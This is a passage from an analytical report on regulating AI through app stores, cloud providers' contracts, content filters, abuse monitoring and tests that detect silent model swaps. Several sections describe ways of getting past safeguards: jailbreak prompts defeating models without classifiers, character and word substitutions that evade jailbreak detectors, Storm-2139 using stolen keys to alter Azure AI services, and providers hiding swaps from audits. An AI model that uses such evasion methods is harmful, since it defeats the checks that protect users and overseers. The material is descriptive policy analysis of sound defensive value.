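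The threat of removal may therefore be more useful than removal itself. X restricted Grok's image tools on its own servers, which changed every copy of the app at once without approval from Apple or Google. It could have lifted the restriction just as easily. In June 2026 Apple added a step between a warning and removal. MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) reports that Apple may now remove an app if its developer has no plan for correcting content violations, and keep it out until the developer can show improvement. Apple can still remove an app immediately for repeated or extreme violations.

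State governments have mostly acted against Grok's owner. Sherman reports that the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon have sued SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, over Grok's sexualised images. She wants attorneys general to pursue the stores as well. In May, UltraViolet's political arm sent attorneys general a letter asking them to do so, signed by more than 50 organisations.

### What happens when the model changes

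A change to the model leads to a new review only if it also requires a change to the app. The most obvious case is a model that is built into the app and runs on the phone. To swap or fine-tune it, the developer submits an update, and reviewers can try the new version. Apple requires developers to describe new features and product changes specifically to the reviewers. But the public release notes may describe simple performance improvements in general terms, and a developer might reasonably count a better model as a simple performance improvement.

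If the model runs on a server, the developer can swap or fine-tune it without submitting anything to Apple. The developer must still keep the age rating accurate and prevent forbidden content, and Apple can remove the app if it finds a violation. Rule 2.5.19 adds a penalty for misrepresenting an app in review and then changing it, for example by adding features. An app that starts producing nude images clearly falls under this rule. A homework app whose new model makes more algebra mistakes has the same features as before, and Apple's rule does not appear to require its developer to tell anyone. The developer may not know about the change, because the company that supplies the model can alter it too, and researchers have measured such changes in model behavior.

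If an app switches from a model on the phone to a remote one and begins sending personal data to another company's AI, Apple's rules require the developer to disclose this and ask each user for permission. The developer will usually have to submit an update to add the request. An app that tells users it sends their data to OpenAI needs a new disclosure if the developer switches to Google's model, but not if OpenAI replaces one version of its model with another. Whether a new disclosure is needed therefore depends on which company receives the data, although a change of version may affect users more than a change of company.

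Google's AI policy applies to an app's output wherever the model runs, so changing or moving the model does not affect the developer's duties. The policy does not require developers to give notice or retest the app when the model changes. Google Play forbids apps from downloading executable code from outside the store, but this rule, like Apple's similar one, does not cover a remote model's answers because they are not code.

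Developers can avoid part of this system in the European Union and Japan, where Apple allows other app marketplaces on the iPhone and applies fewer rules to the apps they carry. In the April 2026 guidelines, these rules include the one on downloaded code but not the ban on pornography or the specific duty to filter a chatbot's output. In October, Apple said it would also keep apps that facilitate human trafficking or child exploitation off these marketplaces.

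### WhatsApp and the competition objection

A host can use its power to exclude harmful models to keep out competitors as well. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, lets businesses connect to the messaging service through an API, and AI companies had used it to offer chatbots to WhatsApp users. In October 2025, Meta changed the terms to exclude, from January 15, 2026, companies whose main product on the service was a general-purpose AI assistant. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot had to leave, while Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, stayed.

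Italy's competition authority was already investigating how Meta had added Meta AI to WhatsApp. In December 2025 it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while the investigation continued, because it feared lasting damage to competition. That same month, the European Commission opened a case covering the rest of the European Economic Area. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta that, in its preliminary view, the exclusion broke EU competition rules, and that it intended to impose its own interim measures.

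Meta replied that chatbots had strained systems it had built for other purposes. It also argued that the Italian authority was wrong to treat WhatsApp as a kind of app store, since AI companies could reach people through the real app stores, their own websites and partnerships with other firms. In March 2026 Meta offered to readmit rival chatbots in Europe for twelve months in return for a fee.

Meta's argument that AI companies can reach users in other ways is partly convincing, because ChatGPT became hugely popular without WhatsApp. It is weaker for a small company that cannot easily persuade people to install another app. The argument about strain would be more convincing if Meta had limited the number of messages instead of excluding a type of company. Under the new terms, an airline could still use a language model to answer its customers, but the company that made the model could not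 offer it as an assistant. The terms restricted companies based on their type of business, regardless of how their chatbots behaved.

Meta did not present the exclusion mainly as a safety measure, but a host legally responsible for every model on its platform could. It could say, perhaps truthfully, that it had tested its own model and could not vouch for anyone else's. Apple is in a similar position because it reviews other companies' AI assistants while promoting Siri AI. A government that relies on hosts would need to require them to publish criteria that apply equally to their own models, and to let excluded companies appeal to someone outside the host.

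### State laws on app stores

Several US states have started passing laws that regulate app stores, though to protect children and not specifically to address AI. Utah passed the first in March 2025, and Texas and Louisiana followed that year. The stores must verify each account holder's age group, link a child's account to a parent's, and obtain the parent's consent before the child downloads an app or makes a purchase in it. They must also share the age group with the app's developer. Under California's milder approach, due to begin in January 2027, the person who sets up a device states the user's age, and the operating system gives apps the user's age group.

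The Utah and Texas laws require developers to notify the app store of significant changes to their terms of service or privacy policy, including those that materially alter what the app does, and parents must then consent again. A developer that adds a romantic companion to a homework app and revises its terms would probably have to give notice, but one that replaces the model without changing the terms probably would not, even if the new model talks to children quite differently.

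The Texas law was due to take effect on January 1, 2026. On December 23, 2025, Robert Pitman, a federal judge in Austin, blocked it with a preliminary injunction in cases brought by a technology trade group and by students. He found that the law probably violated the First Amendment, and compared it to making bookshops check every customer's age at the door and get a parent's consent before selling a child a book. His order was not a final judgment and did not bind courts in other states. The main duties under Utah's law were set to begin in May 2026, and those under Louisiana's in July 2026.

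Pitman objected that the Texas law restricted access to almost every app, including those with news or schoolwork. A narrower law that required stores to act on specific warnings about illegal images would restrict much less speech. It would also be more practical for stores, because confirming a complaint about a particular app is far easier than predicting what a remote model will produce.

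## Cloud providers' terms of use

App reviewers cannot see a model that runs on a remote server, but the company that owns the server handles every prompt and answer. Three large US companies rent out models this way: Amazon Web Services (AWS) through Bedrock, Microsoft through Foundry, part of its Azure cloud, and Google through Google Cloud. All three offer other companies' models alongside their own. They set conditions on how customers use the models, scan for abuse and can cut customers off, mostly under private contracts.

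### The chain of contracts

Suppose a record vendor uses Claude, a family of language models from Anthropic, through Amazon Bedrock to add a short written summary to each sepsis warning. The vendor must follow two sets of terms. Anthropic sells Claude on Bedrock, so the vendor is subject to Anthropic's commercial terms, which appear in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. AWS adds its own customer agreement and policies. The hospital signs neither set because its contract is with the vendor.

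Prohibitions nevertheless pass down to the hospital. Anthropic's terms require both the vendor and its users to follow Anthropic's usage policy, which a nurse using the software has probably never seen. AWS (2025) forbids customers to use its AI services, or let anyone else use them, for purposes such as deception, harassment and unlawful tracking, and applies the ban to other companies' models too. Google Cloud (2025) similarly extends its acceptable use policy to customers' end users. To protect itself, the vendor has to copy these bans into its contract with the hospital.

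The cloud companies also set conditions for medical uses, though they rarely check compliance in advance. AWS counts medical diagnosis as a "consequential decision", so the vendor must assess the risks, test the system and provide human oversight. Microsoft requires customers to test their applications thoroughly and continuously. AWS can ask the vendor how it uses the model and whether it complies, but its policy doesn't require the vendor to submit test results before launch, or even to declare compliance, whereas ONC made vendors declare that they met its criteria. Anthropic asks for a usage form before a customer first uses its models on Bedrock, but an organisation can submit it once for all its accounts, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025).

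Providers' terms pass responsibility down to their customers but offer few guarantees. Anthropic does not promise that Claude's answers are accurate, and it requires the vendor to warn users to check them. With some exceptions, it limits its liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Under the AWS customer agreement, customers are responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, even if they did not authorise it, unless AWS caused the problem by breaking the agreement.

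The model makers' terms also differ, so swapping models can change what the vendor may do. Twelve Labs, which makes models that analyse video, forbids customers to use them for medical advice, diagnosis or treatment. Cohere, which develops language models, makes customers responsible for checking that the models' answers are accurate enough for their purpose, but forbids using the models for "benchmarking". Under Cohere's terms, a vendor could presumably test its own sepsis summaries, but it would need legal advice before publishing a comparison with a rival model.

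Several parties can stop the service, and the hospital has little influence over any of them.

| Who can act | Whom they can cut off | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for Claude on Bedrock | The vendor | Misuse by the vendor or any of its users, a security risk, a legal ban or a large rise in costs |
| Writer, another model maker on Bedrock | The vendor, by requiring AWS to act | Misuse, a security risk or a legal ban |
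| AWS | The vendor, from one model or all of Bedrock | Breach of AWS's or the model maker's terms, or failure to answer questions |
| Microsoft | The vendor | Microsoft decides that the vendor has broken its rules |
| The vendor | The hospital or one of its users | Whatever their contract allows |

If someone at one hospital misuses Claude, Anthropic's terms allow it to suspend the vendor's access, and every other hospital that buys from the vendor could lose its summaries. Anthropic only has to make reasonable efforts to give notice, and it accepts no liability for the consequences. Kraakman worried about this harm to innocent third parties. A vendor can reduce the risk by giving each hospital a separate account, or by designing the software so that the sepsis warning still appears without its summary.

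A government can also use the chain to stop a model quickly. In June 2026 Anthropic asked AWS to revoke every customer's access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, citing a US export control directive. The models had been available on Bedrock for three days, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). AWS has since restored access to Fable 5. The directive did not depend on a certificate for the host or a finding about any particular customer.

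### How the clouds look for misuse

A prompt to one of OpenAI's models on Azure goes through two systems. The first is a real-time content filter. Microsoft runs the prompt and the model's answer through classifiers, which are smaller models that sort text into categories. By default, Microsoft filters text for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and blocks anything it rates as medium severity or higher. It also checks prompts for attempts to override the model's safeguards, and answers for copyrighted text and code.

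The second system, abuse monitoring, looks for signs of repeated misuse in customers' traffic over time. If it finds them, Microsoft may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review. Another AI model usually reviews the sample first, and Microsoft employees then review it if necessary. The employees can see only traffic that the system has flagged or that forms part of a suspicious pattern. Microsoft notifies the customer and can restrict or suspend its access. Microsoft does not pass prompts or answers to OpenAI.

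How much data a provider keeps depends on both the cloud and the model. The table shows the standard terms, before any exemption, from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Microsoft's documentation and Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*.

| Cloud and model | Prompts and answers kept for abuse checks | Whose staff may read them | Does an outside model maker receive them? |
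|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, Claude Opus 4.8 | None | Nobody's | No |
| AWS, most OpenAI models | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | Nobody's, since the checks are automated | No |
| AWS, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All traffic, up to 30 days | AWS's, if flagged | No |
| Azure, OpenAI models | A sample of suspicious traffic | Microsoft's | No |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Suspicious prompts, up to 90 days | Google's | Not applicable |
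| Google Cloud, Claude Fable 5 | All traffic, up to 30 days | Google's, if flagged | Yes, Anthropic |

Cloud providers change their terms often. An older version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, still current in April 2026, stated that no human would review customers' prompts. A certifier that approved a hospital product based on that commitment would have had to reassess the product within months.

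Models available through the same cloud account can also differ in who runs them and who processes the customer's data. AWS runs copies of outside models in accounts that, according to AWS, the model makers cannot enter. On Azure, Anthropic operates Claude and processes the customer's data. An earlier Microsoft privacy notice referred customers to Anthropic for information about how Anthropic screens Claude's content. Microsoft also says that it has evaluated the models it sells directly, but not Anthropic's. A vendor that switches from an OpenAI model to Claude on Azure therefore gets a different data processor and loses Microsoft's evaluation, even though its account stays the same.

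### Exemptions for approved customers

Large customers can often avoid part of this scrutiny. Any Azure customer can adjust how strict the content filters are, but needs Microsoft's approval to switch them off, wholly or partly, or to change the abuse monitoring. Only customers with a Microsoft account team or a place in an eligible programme can apply. Once Microsoft approves a change to monitoring, it stops storing prompts for human review, though automated checks may continue. By default, Google Cloud exempts customers with a negotiated Master Agreement from the logging of suspicious prompts for most of Google's own models.

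There are good reasons for exemptions. As AWS explains in a blog post for public-sector customers, safety mechanisms cannot distinguish malicious intent from legitimate need. A nurse writing up a patient's suicide attempt may use the same words as someone looking for a method, and a filter that blocks both will interfere with care. Hospitals must also by law keep patients' records confidential, which is hard to do if a cloud employee reads them.

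Exempting customers from human review weakens detection, and Microsoft warns that monitoring without it may be less accurate. The exemption also makes scrutiny depend partly on a customer's size and relationship with the provider. A hospital chain and an intelligence agency could both qualify, although the agency is much more likely to use a model for surveillance.

This conflict became public when Anthropic's Fable 5 arrived on Bedrock in June 2026. Customers had to agree to let Anthropic receive their prompts and the model's answers and keep them for 30 days. InfoQ collected the complaints. Many organisations had chosen Bedrock because AWS did not pass their data to model makers. One user pointed out that US law required a special contract before an outside company could handle patients' data, and that their organisation had such a contract with AWS but not with Anthropic.

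Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues for keeping the data because the most sophisticated abuse can consist of many small tasks, spread over several sessions and accounts, that each look harmless. A system that checks each exchange and then deletes it cannot connect them. Stolen passwords are also hard to spot unless someone compares an account's current traffic with its past behaviour. Both arguments are convincing and also apply to less capable models, though the potential damage is smaller.

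Two compromises followed. On Bedrock, AWS now keeps the data and does any human review itself. AWS's *Data retention* explains that some model makers require this review as a condition of access, and that customers whose settings forbid it cannot use those models. Anthropic decides which customers may use Claude without retention. Anthropic also announced a scheme, developed with more than 100 customers, under which monitoring data can stay in the customer's cloud storage. Anthropic's software still analyses the data, but it sends any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate.

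The second compromise suits a hospital whose password has been stolen, because the hospital is the victim and wants to know about the misuse. It is much less useful if the customer is responsible for the misuse. Practice Fusion's managers, for example, already knew that their alert favoured opioids and would not have needed a warning.

### Filters that stay when the model changes

The strongest argument for regulating the host is that its content filter is separate software, which checks whatever text passes through it. When the vendor replaces the model, the same filter can check the new model's answers, whereas the old model card is out of date. Fine-tuning also leaves the filter unchanged, though it can weaken a model's trained habit of refusing harmful requests.

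Cloud providers already work partly this way. Microsoft applies its default text filters to nearly all models in its catalogue. It also lets customers set minimum controls for every model in their subscriptions, so a hospital group could stop one department from launching a new chatbot with weaker filters than the old one. AWS may run its classifiers on customers' fine-tuned models as well as the originals. This consistency is valuable because the safeguards built into models differ even between versions of the same model, as AWS notes in its public-sector post.

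A filter is also much easier for a regulator to test than a model. A laboratory could feed it thousands of harmful and harmless texts and count the mistakes, without needing to know which model had written them. The result would remain valid after a model swap, as long as the filter stayed the same and the new model produced similar kinds of text. No other host rule in the earlier cases is as useful to a certifier. ONC could have certified a filter by testing it, which it could not do for a card left blank for someone to fill in.

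There is good evidence that separate filters can work. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested filters designed to block information about chemical weapons and similar dangers. They attacked a Claude model with 10,000 automatically written prompts intended to defeat its safeguards, and 86% succeeded without the filters, compared with 4.4% with them. The filters increased refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points but required about 24% more computation. Anthropic built them for a few narrow subjects, so the results do not measure how well a general filter for hate or violence performs.

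Attackers can also adapt to a filter. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) tested six systems, including Microsoft's, that detect attempts to override a model's safeguards. Altering characters or replacing words in a prompt could hide an attack from the detector while leaving it intelligible to the model, and some of these methods evaded detection every time. The results suggest that a laboratory would have to keep writing new tests, because developers could train a filter on any fixed set, much as eClinicalWorks had prepared for sixteen drug codes.

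Even a good filter produces many false alarms if abuse is rare. Suppose a cloud company handles a million prompts a day, of which 100 are abusive, and its filter catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the rest. The filter would flag 95 abusive prompts and about 5,000 legitimate ones, so only about one flag in 54 would be correct. Making the filter less sensitive would reduce false alarms but miss more abuse. Cloud providers therefore look for repeated patterns and review samples before they suspend anyone.

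A filter may also fail to cover the new model. Microsoft states in the documentation for an older version of its Foundry portal that its filters check only text for two Meta models that also accept images. A hospital that moved from a text model to one of these would have the same filter, but it would not check images. The default filters do not apply to audio models such as OpenAI's Whisper, which turns speech into text. A regulator would therefore have to specify which kinds of input and output a filter must cover, and require a new test when a change of model adds another.

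The more serious limitation is that these filters screen for offensive or dangerous content, which most medical errors don't contain. A filter would have no reason to block "low risk of sepsis", even if the patient had sepsis. A record vendor could build more relevant checks, such as blocking any summary that mentions a drug missing from the patient's record, or withholding a risk score if a laboratory result is out of date. These checks would also still work if the model were replaced. But the vendor would have to predict each likely error, and the checks would not catch a sepsis case that the model missed for an unforeseen reason.

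### Stolen keys and a lawsuit

Microsoft's dispute with a group it calls Storm-2139 arose after the group got past these systems. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members used customers' login details exposed on public websites to enter their AI accounts, altered what the services could do, and sold access to others with instructions for making forbidden content. Buyers produced sexual images of celebrities without their consent. The services included Azure OpenAI and OpenAI's DALL-E image generator, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*.

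In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court let it seize a website central to the group's operation, and some members began blaming one another. Microsoft used what it learned to identify several of them. In February 2025 it named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer cases to criminal investigators.

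Microsoft's contract terms did little to prevent any of this. The thieves were using the accounts of customers who had agreed to the terms, so suspending an account would have punished the victim first. Microsoft needed a court order to act against the group's website. The seizure probably disrupted the group, as Microsoft claims, but the company's evidence is mostly the reaction in the group's own messages, which does not show how many buyers found another seller.

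The case also strengthens Anthropic's argument for monitoring accounts over time. If an accounting firm's account suddenly generates a burst of sexual images, anyone who knows what the firm normally does can easily recognise the theft. A filter that checks each request separately lacks that information.

### An Israeli military unit's cloud storage

Microsoft knew that Israel's defence ministry was a customer but not what the ministry was doing with its technology. In May 2025, after employee protests, Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or had broken Microsoft's terms of use. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents. Microsoft added that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other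 companies' clouds.

On August 6 the Guardian, working with two Israeli publications, reported that a military intelligence unit was using Microsoft's Azure to store huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company hired a law firm to investigate, and on September 25 it told employees that it had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

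In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, described how the company had reached this decision. He wrote that investigators examined Microsoft's own accounts, documents and messages but not the customer's content, because Microsoft had promised to keep that private. The company's records supported parts of the Guardian's story, including details of how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

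Business records could therefore support an accusation, but they had not prompted one. A large amount of stored data could be anything, including satellite images or backups of office email. Microsoft had access to the same kinds of records during its first review and found nothing wrong. It might have looked harder then, but only someone who knew what the files contained could have recognised the breach with confidence.

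The withdrawal may also have come too late to matter much. According to a Guardian report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit appeared to move the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions, so it is unclear whether the transfer to AWS happened. If it did, Kraakman's third condition failed, because the customer went to another gatekeeper after the first refused.

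In October Human Rights Watch (2025) published a letter in which it and other groups urged Microsoft to go further and suspend any business that contributed to serious abuses by Israeli government bodies. Microsoft had taken a narrower view and continued to provide Israel with cybersecurity. Either position is defensible as company policy, but a private company decided which parts of a foreign army could use its services, after a newspaper investigation and without a ruling from a regulator or a court.

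### Claude and the Maven system

The company that made a model may know no more than the cloud provider about how it is used. Palantir, a US data-analysis company, supplies the American military with Maven, a system that helps officers choose targets. In November 2024, Palantir and Anthropic announced an arrangement with AWS to offer Anthropic's model, Claude, to US defence and intelligence agencies. Maven was reportedly using Claude when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026.

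Palantir's Maven software helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored, and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

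In June The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He said that a human makes the final decision. His lack of knowledge is believable, because a supplier would not normally see the details of a military operation. It also means that Anthropic could not have told the public, or a regulator, whether anyone had followed its usage policy.

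Rules about human control are especially hard to enforce from a distance. AWS forbids customers to use its AI services to perform a lethal function in a weapon "without human authorization or control". A rate of 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average, is not enough to establish whether humans had control, because many officers may have worked at once and may have studied some targets for weeks beforehand. A cloud company that read every prompt would still not know whether an officer had examined the evidence or merely approved what appeared on the screen, because only the military has the records that could settle this.

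### Making clouds part of the regulatory system

A 2024 paper by Heim and colleagues proposes giving cloud providers formal duties instead of leaving them to enforce their own contracts. Providers would protect models and data centres from theft and keep records of important customers and their AI work. They would also verify what customers claim to be doing and act against those who break the law, for example by refusing service.

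The proposal relies mainly on technical and billing records, which reveal large training runs because these occupy thousands of chips for weeks. This makes sense if the government wants to learn who is building the most powerful models, but the records are much less useful for checking how people use AI. A sepsis model is small enough to train on an ordinary server, and a hospital's requests to Claude look much like a bank's in a billing record.

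In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed putting part of this idea into law. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identities of their foreign customers, as would foreign companies that resold US cloud services. American cloud companies would also have had to report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model with the potential to help in cyberattacks. A company with an approved programme for deterring abuse could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks.

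The department had not issued a final rule when President Biden left office in January 2025. President Trump then revoked the 2023 AI order that was the legal basis for the reporting duty. He did not revoke the order authorizing the identity checks, which he had signed in January 2021, on the last full day of his first term. The government therefore kept a legal basis for identity checks, but the proposed rule is not binding.

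Identity checks would have done little in the three cases above. Storm-2139 used the accounts of real customers, who would have passed the checks. Microsoft had a long commercial relationship with Israel's defence ministry, and everyone involved in Maven knew that the customer was the US military. The missing information was what the customer, or the thief, was doing. Heim and colleagues could fairly reply that the rule was meant instead to stop foreign groups from secretly renting the computing power to train a dangerous model.

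The main objection to giving cloud companies more duties is that they would have to look at customers' content to learn what customers are doing. Hospitals, law firms and newspapers store confidential material that a cloud employee should not read, let alone pass to a government. One compromise is to inspect content only for a few serious dangers and to let software do most of the inspection. AWS already does this for images of child sexual abuse. It detects them automatically, may block the request and review the image, and may report it to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Few people object, because the images are illegal almost everywhere and nobody needs to interpret the customer's purpose. Surveillance and bad medical advice are far harder to define.

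Strict rules for one cloud also encourage customers to use another. InfoQ quoted a German user who called Anthropic's original data-sharing condition a "deal breaker" and expected many European companies to agree. Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme would need international cooperation. Competition also limits what a provider will do voluntarily, since the one with the most intrusive monitoring may lose business to a less intrusive competitor.

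Some customers do not need a cloud company, because developers of open-weight models publish the trained model for anyone to download and run on a private machine. The Chinese company Alibaba has done this with its Qwen models, which AWS also offers on Bedrock. A customer using Qwen on Bedrock has to follow AWS's policies, and AWS may scan for abuse. If the customer runs a downloaded copy on a private machine instead, only Alibaba's licence applies, and Alibaba cannot see what the customer does with the model.

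The size of a model somewhat limits who can run it outside the cloud. The Qwen models on Bedrock range from 30 billion to 480 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour. A hobbyist can run the smallest on a powerful home computer, but the largest needs a server that costs far more. A hospital could afford such a server, and might reasonably prefer to use its own because patients' data would never leave the building. It would then have to install its own filters, and no cloud company would notice if it did not.

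## Can a host tell which model it is calling?

A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own server knows which file it installed. But a medical records vendor that calls a model remotely often has only the name it requested as evidence of which model answered. A certificate for the vendor's software would then depend on the claims of a model provider that the certifier has never examined. Since 2023, researchers have measured how often the model behind a name changes and looked for ways to detect these changes.

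### How a model changes behind its name

Many model names are aliases that the provider can point at a newer version without telling each customer. In *Same Name, Moving Target*, a letter to a medical journal, Zhang (2026) lists several versions that OpenAI released as "GPT-4" from March 2023 onwards, and warns that a review pooling studies of "GPT-4" may have combined results from models that behaved differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same alias, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

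Providers also retire models. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, found that four in five genuine moves away from a retired model came after it had stopped responding. The share was higher when the provider had given less notice, and the failures were often silent. If a sepsis warning fails silently, a nurse may take the absence of a warning to mean that the patient is safe.

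A provider can also redirect an old model name to another model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that Together AI, which sells access to open-weight models, did this in January 2026. Customers who requested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 got a larger model, Ministral-3-14B. Together recorded the change in its public log, but a customer who did not read the log would have seen the same name and a working service.

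One name can cover several models at once. OpenAI uses a router to send especially sensitive ChatGPT conversations to models that reason longer, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that outsiders cannot test this at scale. The study also found that ChatGPT behaved very differently in the chat window than through the API. A certifier who tested a model in the chat window could therefore be misled about what a record system would receive.

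Some changes are accidental. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. The faults went undetected for weeks, even though at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. Providers make other changes to save money. For example, a provider can quantise a model, which means storing its parameters less precisely so that it needs less memory and often runs faster. The quantised model keeps the same name, but its answers may differ slightly.

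Gateways, which offer many companies' models through one API, add another party to the chain. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) points out that customers cannot see which model a gateway selects and that a gateway may cut off long prompts earlier than the model would. A long patient record could lose its latest laboratory results this way even if the gateway used the right model.

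### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known early measurements are in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. When the task was to identify whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. On a counting puzzle, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%.

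The fall in accuracy on prime numbers does not show that GPT-4 lost mathematical ability. Half the numbers were prime, and the June version called about 99% of them composite, so it scored about 50%. It would have scored about 2% on a test with only primes and almost 100% on one with only composites. The prompt had asked for step-by-step reasoning, which the March version gave in answers averaging 638 characters, but the June version's answers averaged about four. The model's default answer had changed, and it had largely stopped showing its work. The measure for computer code had a similar weakness. It counted code as a success only if it ran exactly as delivered, so extra formatting could make a correct program fail.

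The study also did not uncover a secret change. OpenAI offered the two versions separately, and Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that they were explicitly different. A single version can also give different answers to the same question. *A Calibrated Instrument* notes that Chen and colleagues found such differences in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. This variation is too small to explain the results, since 67.6% of GPT-4's answers to the counting puzzle changed between March and June.

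These criticisms matter more to someone ranking models than to a host. If a record system expects a score in a certain format and a new version of the model adds a sentence before the score, the warning may fail even though the model is as capable as before. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists this among the common faults that follow a model update.

### Comparing the answers with the original model

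*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for whether an API serves the model it names. The tester needs a trustworthy set of answers to compare with the API's. For an open-weight model, the tester can produce these by running the published version. For a closed model, answers saved earlier from the same API can show whether the model has changed.

The tester sends the same prompts to both models and collects several answers to each. In the main experiment there were 25 prompts, each a fragment of a Wikipedia article to continue, and an average of ten answers per prompt. Comparing single answers would be useless, because models choose words partly at random and the same model rarely writes the same paragraph twice. The test instead takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same character. It then combines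 three averages:

distance = similarity within the reference answers + similarity within the API's answers − 2 × similarity between the two sets

If both sets come from the same model, the three averages are nearly equal and the distance is close to zero. Suppose two reference answers match in 20 positions on average, two API answers match in 24, and one answer from each set matches in 18. The distance is 20 + 24 − 2 × 18 = 8. To check whether chance could produce a distance of 8, the tester can pool the answers, split them at random into two new sets, and recalculate the distance, repeating this 1,000 times. If fewer than ten of the random distances are 8 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

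In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies that offered four of Meta's open-weight Llama models. Each endpoint was one company's API for one model, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon Bedrock's four, gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published models. Every endpoint run by Microsoft's Azure and Together AI passed. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, is a co-founder of Together, and says the company did not know about the research before publication.

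A failed test does not prove that a company used a cheaper model. Quantisation, a hidden watermark or a mistake in the settings could also change the answers. Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. But the size of the difference was only moderately related to accuracy on a programming test, so a hospital could not use it to judge whether a model had become worse at its task.

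### Which tests work, and what they cost

A provider that wants to hide a swap can defeat several obvious checks. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked models to identify themselves. The models gave at most their family name and developer, and a hidden instruction could often make them answer falsely. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style distinguished quantised models from the originals with accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing. Exam scores were little better as evidence, since a large Llama model scored 78.17% on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, and its quantised version scored 77.84%.

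In Cai and colleagues' experiments, the two-sample test also failed when only 20% of the answers came from the quantised model. A provider could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

Some APIs return text along with how likely the model considered each possible next token (a word or part of a word). In a 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues used these figures to monitor 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months, sending only the letter "x" and asking for one token. They found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, 34 of them in open-weight models, but had no independent way to confirm them. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius, replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

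The group's 2026 method needs only text. It searches for prompts where two words are almost equally likely to come first in the model's answer. A tiny change to the model breaks this near tie, and one of the words disappears from the answers. Over 23 days, the method found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints, including Together's redirected Mistral model.

The table shows what it would cost to check one endpoint every hour for a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The AUC measures how well each method distinguished altered models from unaltered ones. The last figure comes from a later experiment with a somewhat different set of models.

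| Method | Cost per year | AUC | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | $332 | 0.88 | A provider can recognise the questions |
| Two-sample test | $146 | 0.67 | Misses many small changes |
| Token probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 | Only 23% of the endpoints checked return them |
| Tied first words | $2.20 | 0.90 | No suitable prompts found for about a fifth of endpoints |

Cost is therefore no longer a good reason for a host to skip monitoring its supplier. But these methods only detect that something has changed. They don't show whether the change matters, and a switch to new chips can trigger the same alarm as a switch to a new model.

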